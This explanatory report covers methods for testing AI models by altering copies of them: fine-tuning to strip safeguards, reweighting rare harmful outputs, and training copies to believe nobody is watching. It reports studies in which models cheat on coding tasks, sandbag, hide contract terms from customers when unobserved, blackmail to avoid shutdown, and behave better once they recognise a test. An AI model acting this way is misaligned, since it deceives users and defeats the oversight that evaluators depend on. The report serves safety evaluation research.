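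Fine-tuning did not always outdo prompt attacks. On the original Llama model, which was not one of the 65, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best alteration 71%. In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues tested whether the original Llama and eight fine-tuned versions of it would comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning outdid the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except one that its maker had trained to comply with everything. Both exceptions were models with little or nothing for fine-tuning to unlock. The upper limit may hold mainly for models whose developers have suppressed an ability, and a developer that has suppressed nothing has less reason to rely on it.

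The prompt attacks in these comparisons each consisted of a single message. When Che and colleagues tried a commercial attack that uses several turns of conversation, fine-tuning no longer tended to do better. Real attackers can hold conversations, so comparing only single-message attacks leaves a serious gap.

The limit also depends on how hard the tester tries. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show this in *TAMPERBENCH*, a collection of standard attacks for testing whether a model's safeguards survive alteration. They trained Qwen3-8B with a defence called Booster and then fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests. The model scored 0.07 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after a weak version of this attack, and at least 0.82 after the full-strength version. A tester who tried only the weak attack would have set the upper limit far too low.

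Results may not carry over to other tests, even within one subject. Che and colleagues found that the amount of knowledge an alteration recovered on their biology test poorly predicted how a model would do on a biology evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A developer that wants an upper limit for several dangerous abilities therefore has to alter and test copies for each.

Applied strictly, the limit would also reject many models that might be safe to offer as a closed service. Suppose a developer accepts a model only if its altered copy answers fewer than half of the biology questions correctly. Models from seven of the eight unlearning methods would fail, although none of the five prompt attacks raised those models' accuracy above 39%. Some of these rejections could be right, because a better prompt may exist, but the experiment can't show how many.

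Altered copies are still useful as one source of evidence among several. Che and colleagues tried to predict how well the best prompt attack would work on a model from the results of other attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included alterations (1 is a perfect fit). Alterations did not help predict how well the average prompt attack would work, so they are useful for estimating the worst case.

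A developer can reasonably rely on the upper limit if it has checked the pattern on its own earlier models, tried several kinds of fine-tuning and left a margin. The original Llama model exceeded its limit by 4 points, so a copy that passes by 2 points provides little assurance.

### Reweighting the copy's answers

Reweighting can be used even when the copy behaves differently from the released model. Suppose the released model gives a certain harmful answer once in 4 million attempts, and an altered copy gives it once in 1,000. Each time the copy gives that answer, the tester counts it as 0.00025 of a harmful answer, which is 1/4,000,000 divided by 1/1,000.

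Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to chatbots. They use activation steering to obtain a copy that gives harmful answers more often, collect k answers x₁, …, x_k from it, and estimate the released model's chance of a harmful answer as

(1/k) × [h(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) p(x_k)/q(x_k)].

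Here h(x) is 1 if a judge finds answer x harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the released model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the copy gives it. The answer's weight is p(x)/q(x). An answer appears in the copy's sample with probability q(x) and counts for p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x), the probability that the released model gives it.

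For example, a tester might collect 500 answers from a steered copy and find 200 harmful ones, whose weights average 0.00025. The weights of the harmful answers add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, so the released model gives a harmful answer to this prompt about once in 10,000 attempts. If the tester had instead collected 500 answers from the released model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

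The precision of the estimate depends on two quantities, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain. If r is the share of the copy's answers that are harmful, and D measures how unequal the weights of those harmful answers are, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is

[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / k.

In the example, r is 0.4. If all the harmful answers had the same weight, D would be zero and the standard error would be about 5.5% of the estimate. A tester sampling from the released model would need about 3.3 million answers to be as precise. In practice the weights are far from equal, so sampling from the altered copy saves fewer answers than this.

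### What the method found

Angell and colleagues first counted how many requests could draw a harmful answer at all. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreaks. For each request, they collected each model's most likely answer, then 10,000 randomly varied ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: single most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
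|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge was an AI model, and the figures in the right-hand column are very sensitive to its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge was usually more accurate than that, but some of the increase may still come from misjudged answers.

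With reweighting, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers using 10 to 20 times fewer. They could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and for made-up facts in reply to harmless questions, and it helped most where these were rare.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, where reweighting would be most useful. If the true chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary answers contains none 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers out of this comparison. Some of their estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

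Yang and colleagues tested reweighting on much rarer events, choosing ones whose probability they could calculate in another way. In most tests, they estimated how likely a model was to use a particular word somewhere in a short text. A model computes a probability for every possible next word, so they could add up the chosen word's chances even if it never appeared. Their copies had altered weights instead of steered activations. For words with a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion, estimates based on only 128 answers from a copy of the small model GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value 95% of the time.

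This is strong evidence that the mathematics works in practice for very rare events, but the test was easier than a safety evaluation. The texts had at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The method also performed worse as the task became more complex. With Gemma-2, a model about 20 times larger than GPT-2, it needed about four times as many answers for the same accuracy. When the event was that three particular words appeared in any order, the method reduced the total work, including preparing the copy, by a factor of 11 at most. For the more common combinations, ordinary sampling took less work.

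### Failures that the copy rarely shows

The formula is correct on average for any copy that can give every harmful answer the released model can. A language model assigns some probability to every word, so this condition normally holds in theory, unless the tester runs the copy with a setting that blocks unlikely words. However, the copy may give some of these answers so rarely that they never appear in the sample.

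Suppose the released model can fail in two ways. It gives out a dangerous recipe once in 10,000 attempts and writes a threatening letter once in 1,000. The steered copy gives out the recipe 40% of the time but writes the letter only once in 100,000 attempts. In 500 answers from the copy, the tester will probably see about 200 recipes and no letters. The tester's estimate of the released model's overall failure rate will then be one in 10,000, when the true rate is 11 in 10,000.

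About one in 200 such tests will produce a letter. Its weight is 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100, so that one answer adds 100/500, or 20 percentage points, to the estimate. Over many tests, the large overestimates balance the small underestimates, but a developer usually runs only one test before a release, and that test will almost certainly make the model look safer than it is.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many answers a tester needs. Let p(x) and q(x) be the chances that the released model and the altered copy, respectively, give answer x, and let P be the released model's total chance of a harmful answer. The tester needs roughly e^L answers, where L is the average of log(p(x)/(P q(x))) over the harmful answers that the released model would give. If the tester samples from the released model itself, q equals p and e^L is 1/P,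 which is 10,000 for a failure with a chance of one in 10,000. If the tester samples from a copy that gives harmful answers 40% of the time, in the same relative proportions as the released model, e^L is only 2.5.

The rule is precise only if the logarithm varies little between answers. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a condition without this limitation. But the original result already shows that with far fewer answers than e^L, the estimate is likely to be too low, which is the dangerous direction for an acceptance decision.

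Long answers make the problem worse because the differences between the copy and the released model add up word by word. An average difference of 0.05 per word gives L = 15 for a 300-word answer, and e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million. Angell and colleagues limit this by having the released model write the later part of some answers, so the two probabilities for that part are equal and cancel out. AI agents can produce many thousands of words in one task, and neither group tested reweighting on output that long.

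The tester can't tell from the sample what is missing. In the example with the recipe and the letter, the tester would see 200 harmful answers and might find that their weights are nearly equal, which would make the result look precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance calculated from the sample doesn't reliably show whether the estimate has settled. Yang and colleagues make the same point about effective sample size, a common measure of how evenly the weights are spread.

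One safeguard is to sample from the released model as well. In the example, 3,000 ordinary answers would include at least one threatening letter about 95% of the time. Another safeguard is to make several copies in different ways and compare the estimates. If the estimates disagree, at least one copy misses something, though agreement doesn't prove that the copies cover every kind of failure.

### Probabilities, judges and prompts

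To calculate a weight, the tester needs the probability of the whole answer under both models. The developer and anyone else with the models' weights can calculate this, but an outsider who can only chat with the model can't. The probability under the released model, p(x), has to come from the version users will get, with the same sampling settings as the service. If the developer ships a quantized model, p(x) has to be calculated from the quantized weights.

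Mistakes by the judge can distort the estimate more than in ordinary testing. The weights of all possible answers from the copy average exactly 1. In the example with 200 harmful answers out of 500, the harmful ones have tiny weights, so the 300 harmless ones must average about 1.67. If the judge wrongly calls one of these harmful, it adds 1.67/500, or 0.0033, to the estimate, which makes the model look more than 30 times as dangerous as it is. A mistake in the other direction usually has a much smaller effect, since missing one of the 200 harmful answers lowers the estimate by about half a percent. A person should therefore check every answer that has both a harmful verdict and a large weight, and there will normally be few of these.

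Errors don't average out when a judge consistently misses one kind of harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise.

The estimate also applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. They checked a subset of 100 requests by sampling 100 answers per request from the released models. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst wording identified by reweighting.

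This check supports the link between the copy and the released model, because the estimates from the copy correctly identified prompts on which the released model often fails. It also shows that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. To extend estimates for single prompts to a whole deployment, a developer still needs a representative sample of prompts or a forecast for prompts it hasn't seen.

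### Checking that the copy still works

A materials laboratory discards a specimen that cracked during cutting, because a test on it would partly measure the damage from the cutting. Altering a model can also damage it, which can lead a tester to overestimate or underestimate the property being tested.

A damaged copy scores low on a test of ability, so it looks safe to a developer who checks only that score. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the unlearning method TAR seemed to resist alteration far better than the others, with accuracy on the biology test reaching only 36% after the strongest attack. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation even before the attack, scoring 0.12 on a test of conversational quality, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

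A damaged copy may agree to every request on a test of harmfulness after losing the knowledge that would make its help dangerous. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. It may lose at most 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

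The tests covered 21 open models with up to about 8 billion weights, five of which had added defences. Each model faced nine kinds of attack, with 40 settings tried for each. Attackers could tamper successfully with all 21 models. Each reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack that stayed within the limit on lost ability. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights resisted tampering no better.

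The 10% limit is sensible, but the check for it is rough. On the 560 questions used, the limit lets a model that starts at 59% lose about 33 correct answers. One of the defended models started at 18% and could lose only ten, which is close to the sampling error of its score. Because the copies came from the most harmful of 40 settings, some may have met the limit by luck. That model's starting score was also low partly because it wrote out answers when the test required a letter, so a fall in the score can reflect lost formatting skills as well as lost knowledge.

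Hossain and colleagues defend using a single test of ability by showing that when the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell too. But a tester needs evidence that these abilities remain intact when the MMLU-Pro score stays roughly the same. In an evaluation of hacking, for example, it would be safer to measure coding directly.

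Damage to the copy can be less of a problem for reweighting than for the upper limit. If the copy writes gibberish, which the released model would almost never write, those answers get weights close to zero and mostly waste the tester's time. The danger is that the damage may also stop the copy from giving harmful answers that the released model would give.

The results for the 21 models also limit what the developer of a closed model can learn from this kind of test. If fine-tuning can remove every model's refusals, a test of whether refusals survive fine-tuning will reject every model, including those that reliably refuse the prompts their users will send. The developer can learn more about what a closed model knows and can do from the altered copy, and more about how often it refuses from reweighted or ordinary samples.

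## Testing what a model tends to do when the test changes it

Results from an altered copy of a model are harder to interpret in a test of whether the model will deceive its users than in a test of hacking skill. Fine-tuning may teach a skill as well as reveal it, but the copy's score still shows what a given amount of training can achieve with these weights. Tendencies have no comparable upper limit, because a tester can train almost any habit into a model. If a fine-tuned copy lies to customers in 30% of conversations, the original may do the same, or the training may have made the copy dishonest. If the copy never lies, the training may have removed a habit that the original still has.

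### Narrow training, broad changes

In the best-known cautionary experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

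The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that one with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described hunting the person down with a gun.

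Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected only if the copy trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code, since even harmless training can make a model somewhat less aligned. GPT-4o was affected. Of the 12 open models, two were affected with both random seeds and three with only one.

The broad change also came late in training. By step 8 of 40, one DeepSeek-V3.1 copy had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill but did not yet show a significant broad change relative to its control. A real difference may have gone undetected, but the order of events suggests that a light alteration is safer than a heavy one.

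Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, each meant to teach a narrow kind of bad behaviour. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its shift is

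(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these barely shifted. The bad answers therefore caused nearly all of the change, and training as such caused very little.

Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion weights, while Domingues and colleagues saw large effects in much smaller models. The training data probably explain part of the difference. In the newer study, copies trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, though they discriminated more. Some of the extreme results may have other causes. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad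 answers may simply be mistakes. The training method also left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched.

A control can mislead a tester if it differs from the real alteration in superficial features of the data, such as length or format. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and then tried to reverse it with further training. The apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

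### Side effects that standard questions miss

A standard set of questions can miss side effects in the altered copy. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The copy gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

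Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but that rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. Even 10,000 further examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the problem.

Training a model in order to test it can have side effects, which are most likely to appear on prompts that resemble the training material. This is a problem because the prompts in the real test usually resemble that material. The tester chooses them that way so that the training will affect the model's behaviour in the test.

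A single overall score can also hide changes. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned copies with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception, differed between the two copies by more than 0.2.

### Why testers alter models anyway

An unaltered model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

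A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the possibility. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, counting transcripts in which the model's internal signals suggest that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's documentation and objects that the documentation gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

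Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which two Claude models faced a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the usual effect may be smaller because peralice chose the line that had seemed most telling in earlier tests.

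Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's behaviour will look worse once they remove its suspicion of being tested.

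### Steering away the recognition

One way to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested is activation steering, which here means subtracting the pattern of internal signals that distinguishes situations the model treats as tests from those it treats as real. Anthropic used steering in its alignment evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, and suppressing these signals made some of the model's alignment scores worse. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need enough access to use steering too.

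Researchers have also edited the reasoning that OpenAI's reasoning models write before they act, in an experiment described in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*. When the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These opposite effects are better evidence together than either alone that recognising a test affected the models' choices.

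Steering is harder to interpret. Many tests involve ethical dilemmas, so the pattern that marks a test may also carry some of the model's caution about dilemmas. Subtracting it could make the model reckless, and the tester would mistake this for a concealed tendency. Testers can check for this by applying the same edit to tasks that the model already treats as real, where behaviour should change little if the edit removes only suspicion. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much any disturbance changes behaviour.

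Exact reweighting can recover the released model's rate of harmful answers from a steered copy, but it doesn't help here because that rate is for the same prompt, which the released model still recognises as a test.

### Teaching a model that nobody is watching

Another approach leaves the model's suspicion of tests in place but changes what it believes about the consequences. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a second AI model writes many fictional documents that treat a claim as true, and the tester trains a copy of the first model on them. The copy then tends to treat the claim as background knowledge, which is harder to dismiss than a statement in the prompt.

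*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to expose models that misbehave only when they expect to get away with it. In one scenario, Kimi K2.6 plays a sales assistant for a fitness company. The annual membership renews at almost twice the price, and the renewal notice arrives after the deadline for cancelling. A customer asks whether there is anything they should know before paying. In some runs, the prompt includes an IT notice that conversations are not being saved.

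At first, the model usually treated the notice as a possible trap and told the customer about the terms. The researchers then trained it on documents, typically about 1,000 per experiment, in which such notices are always genuine. After this training, it hid the terms in 90% of runs with the notice, up from 11%, and in 14% of runs without it, up from 3%.

The main measure is the gap between the two conditions, which widened from 8 points (11 − 3) to 76 (90 − 14). A general loss of honesty would raise both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes at least part of that effect. The table gives results from five of the experiments, before and after training.

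| Behaviour | Model | With the notice | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the cancellation terms | Kimi K2.6 | 11% → 90% | 3% → 14% |
| Cheating on short coding tasks | DeepSeek V3.1 | 16% → 58% | 0% → 0% |
| Cheating on longer coding tasks | Kimi K2.6 | 39% → 100% | 3% → 32% |
| Sandbagging | Kimi K2.6 | 43% → 96% | 0% → 0% |
| Hiding facts from customers | GPT OSS 120B, trained to seek reward | 9% → 33% | under 1% → under 1% |

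For sandbagging, the notice presented ordinary questions as a test of dangerous capabilities, and the documents made that claim credible. There were originally three longer coding tasks, and the gap shrank on the third. Haroen and colleagues dropped that task after seeing the results, so the row for longer coding tasks is exploratory.

In the first three rows, the prompt gave the model a goal to hide and told it to pursue the goal only when unobserved. In the sandbagging experiment, the prompt told the model to underperform covertly on tests of dangerous capabilities and do its best on everything else. These four experiments show that the documents made the notice believable, but they provide little evidence about finding a tendency that nobody planted. The researchers screened 13 open models for this kind of concealment and found none that showed it naturally. The last row is the best evidence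 because that model's tendency came from earlier training, so the researchers ran four controls on it.

The first was to train the ordinary GPT OSS 120B, which should have no such tendency, on the same documents. It almost never hid facts, with or without the notice, so the documents did not create the behaviour on their own.

For the second, they tested the reward-seeking model on unrelated tasks. It blackmailed 0% of the time in a well-known test scenario, down from 36%, and lied 32% of the time on another test, down from 44%. The researchers attribute these drops to damage from the training. A developer who saw only the altered copy would have concluded that the original model didn't blackmail anyone. Another version, given extra training to preserve its behaviour in similar scenarios, blackmailed 35% of the time.

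The third control used documents of the same length and form about AI infrastructure, with no mention of honesty or evaluations. After these documents, the model hid facts 16% of the time with the notice, compared with 9% originally and 33% after the targeted documents. So 17 of the 24 percentage points of increase depended on the documents' content. The margins of error are wide, and by a rough calculation the 17 points could be anywhere from 4 to 30.

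In the last control, Haroen and colleagues read the model's reasoning and counted the runs in which it believed the notice but was honest anyway. These fell only slightly, from 39% to 34% of all runs, and the researchers found no evidence that honesty had eroded. But the model also believed the notice more often after training, and the honest share of the runs in which it did fell from 81% to 51%. Perhaps only fear of detection had kept the model honest in the runs where it newly believed the notice, which is what the method is meant to reveal. The training may also have made the model less honest whenever it saw the notice. This control can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the second.

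The standard training recipe also caused damage that ordinary checks would miss. The models' written reasoning on alignment tests became much shorter or vanished, while scores on science questions and instruction-following hardly changed. A tester who checked only general ability would have passed a copy that no longer reasoned about whether anyone was watching. To prevent this, the researchers regularly had the copy answer science questions during training and penalised it for drifting from how the original model answered.

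### Designing a neutral alteration

A sound control is a second copy of the model that gets the same amount and kind of training, but with neutral content. The tester should run both copies with and without the cue, then subtract the neutral copy's gap between the two conditions from the targeted copy's gap. The result estimates the effect of the claim itself. Suppose the targeted copy misbehaves in 40% of runs with the cue and 5% without it, and the neutral copy in 15% and 5%. The gaps are 35 and 10 points, so the estimated effect is 25 points. A tester who looked only at the targeted copy would report 35.

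Which documents count as neutral depends on what the tester wants to rule out. Training on documents about infrastructure controls for the effect of training in general, but not for the effect of the subject. Reading a thousand documents about unwatched conversations might itself encourage misbehaviour. Haroen and colleagues have better evidence on this from another experiment, in which Kimi K2.6 could falsify data. They trained each copy of the model on one of two stories about why a monitor was off. Misbehaviour rose by 24 points in one case and 45 in the other when a copy saw the notice matching its story, but didn't rise significantly when it saw the other story's notice. If the copies had learned a general lesson about being unobserved, both notices should have had an effect.

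Training two copies of a model on opposite claims also controls for the subject of the training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

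With the earlier version, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. Neither copy's rate is therefore a good estimate of the original's. The difference between the copies is more informative because their training was closely matched.

Testing a model after different amounts of training can help distinguish a tendency that the training revealed from one it created. Once a model has learned that nobody is watching, training it on more documents should make little difference, whereas a tendency that training creates may keep growing. In the fitness company scenario, Kimi K2.6's misbehaviour with the notice levelled off at about 90% by step 20 and stayed there until step 40, while misbehaviour without the notice remained rare. Misbehaviour without the notice rose slightly at step 50, which Haroen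 and colleagues read as a sign of too much training. The reward-seeking GPT OSS model's gap never levelled off, and was above 70 points at some stages of training and near zero at others.

The tester also needs to compare the altered copy with the original on behaviour that the original shows openly. The copy whose blackmail rate fell from 36% to zero failed this comparison. A developer could also apply the same alteration to an earlier model whose behaviour in real use has already been measured. If the altered copy predicts that behaviour better than the unaltered one does, the developer has some reason to trust the method on the model's successor.

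### Conclusions that hold up

Comparisons between two versions of one model are the most reliable. Under the same procedure, the gap that Højmark and colleagues measured grew from 16 points in the early version of o3 to 78 in the late one, and side effects of the alteration are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Comparisons between unrelated models are less reliable because the same training changed the models that Domingues and colleagues studied by very different amounts.

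A tester can also have good reason to conclude that a model conceals a tendency if the altered copy misbehaves only with the matching cue, misbehaves clearly more than a neutral copy, and does so over a range of training strengths. That should be enough to delay a release while the developer investigates. If the unaltered model misbehaves in a test, the developer doesn't need an altered copy to take the behaviour seriously. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

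The rate measured in a copy does not carry over to the released model. Haroen and colleagues call their gaps lower bounds on the model's tendency, but this holds only if training created none of the gap. Training on the neutral documents may have raised the GPT OSS model's rate by 7 points. The rate also describes a model that believes a specific false claim, in a scenario designed to elicit the behavior, so a developer can't compare it with a limit on failures per million conversations.

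A copy that behaves well provides the weakest evidence, because it may not have learned the claim or the scenario may have given it no reason to misbehave. Before relying on this result, a developer should show that the same procedure exposes a tendency planted in a similar model, and repeat the training several times. Haroen and colleagues knew that their GPT OSS model sought reward, but a tester who examined only one copy at the wrong stage of training would have found no gap.

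## What testing uses up and leaves behind

Firing a bullet to test it destroys the bullet but leaves the test rig ready for the next one. In AI evaluation, the model usually survives because the developer can copy it, but the test becomes less informative. Once someone has fitted the model to a test item, a pass on that item is no longer evidence about other inputs. Evaluations of AI agents can also leave lasting traces outside the model, for instance in the records of a real website.

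### Submitting a rejected model again

A producer whose lot fails can submit it again and hope for a luckier sample. If a bad lot passes with probability 10%, five independent submissions give it a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). A buyer who hears only about the final pass would still think the risk was 10%. Each attempt uses up some of a bullet maker's product, but an AI developer can retest the same model for the price of the computing time.

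A tester who expects several attempts can make each one stricter. To keep the total risk of passing a bad model at 10% over five attempts, the risk on each attempt must be only 2.1%. If the test allows no failures and a model that fails on 1% of prompts counts as bad, a single attempt at 10% risk needs 230 prompts. Each of the five stricter attempts needs 386, for a total of 1,930 if every attempt uses new prompts.

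Reusing the old prompts can be much worse than drawing new ones. Suppose a model fails on 1% of all prompts, including two of the 230 in a test. The developer trains the model to answer those two correctly and repeats the test. The model will almost certainly pass, though it may still fail on nearly 1% of other prompts. This is like replacing the two bad bullets in the sample and shipping the crate. Bell's inspectors went on to check the rest of a rejected lot, but nobody can check every prompt a model might receive.

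The correction may carry over to similar prompts, as the developer hopes. The developer can measure how far it carries over only by testing with prompts that played no part in the correction.

### Training against the test

Anthropic tried this kind of correction on a serious fault. In fictional ethical dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behavior out of Claude. The tests used three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

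The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on better transcripts, in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

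Misbehaviour did not decrease in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, although a developer relying on this test alone would have thought the problem almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

Training material unlike the test worked better. It consisted of transcripts in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of it matched the effect of 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best of the experimental models on an older version of the audit. Because nobody had fitted this model to the test scenarios, its low rate on them was much better evidence of a general improvement.

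Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the lookalike scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. The test items there cover most of what the developer wants to fix. They cover very little of a broad property like honesty, so a developer who has trained on them needs a different test to decide whether to accept the system.

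### Repeated looks at one held-out set

A developer can wear out a test without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each of which fails on 5% of prompts, and scores all of them on the same 500 held-out prompts. If chance affects each score independently, the best version will typically show a failure rate of a little over 3%. If the developer chooses that version and reports its score, the reported failure rate will be well below the true rate of 5%.

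*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an extreme case. An imaginary analyst had a training set and a held-out set, each with 10,000 examples. Every example had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by chance, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. The analyst chose 500 columns of numbers that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, combined them into a classifier, and tested it on the held-out set, where its accuracy was over 63%.

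The analyst kept a column only if its correlation was at least one standard deviation from zero in both sets, with the same sign. About 5% of random columns, or roughly 500 out of 10,000, meet that condition by luck. Each gives a slight advantage on this held-out set, and together they give an advantage of 13 percentage points, which disappears on new data.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program compares the classifier's scores on the training set and the held-out set. If they differ by less than a threshold, which was about 4 points in the experiment, the program returns the training score. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

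In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%. When the researchers made 20 of the columns slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice, but the proof's guarantee doesn't apply to it. In theory, the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the questions reveal a large gap between the scores.

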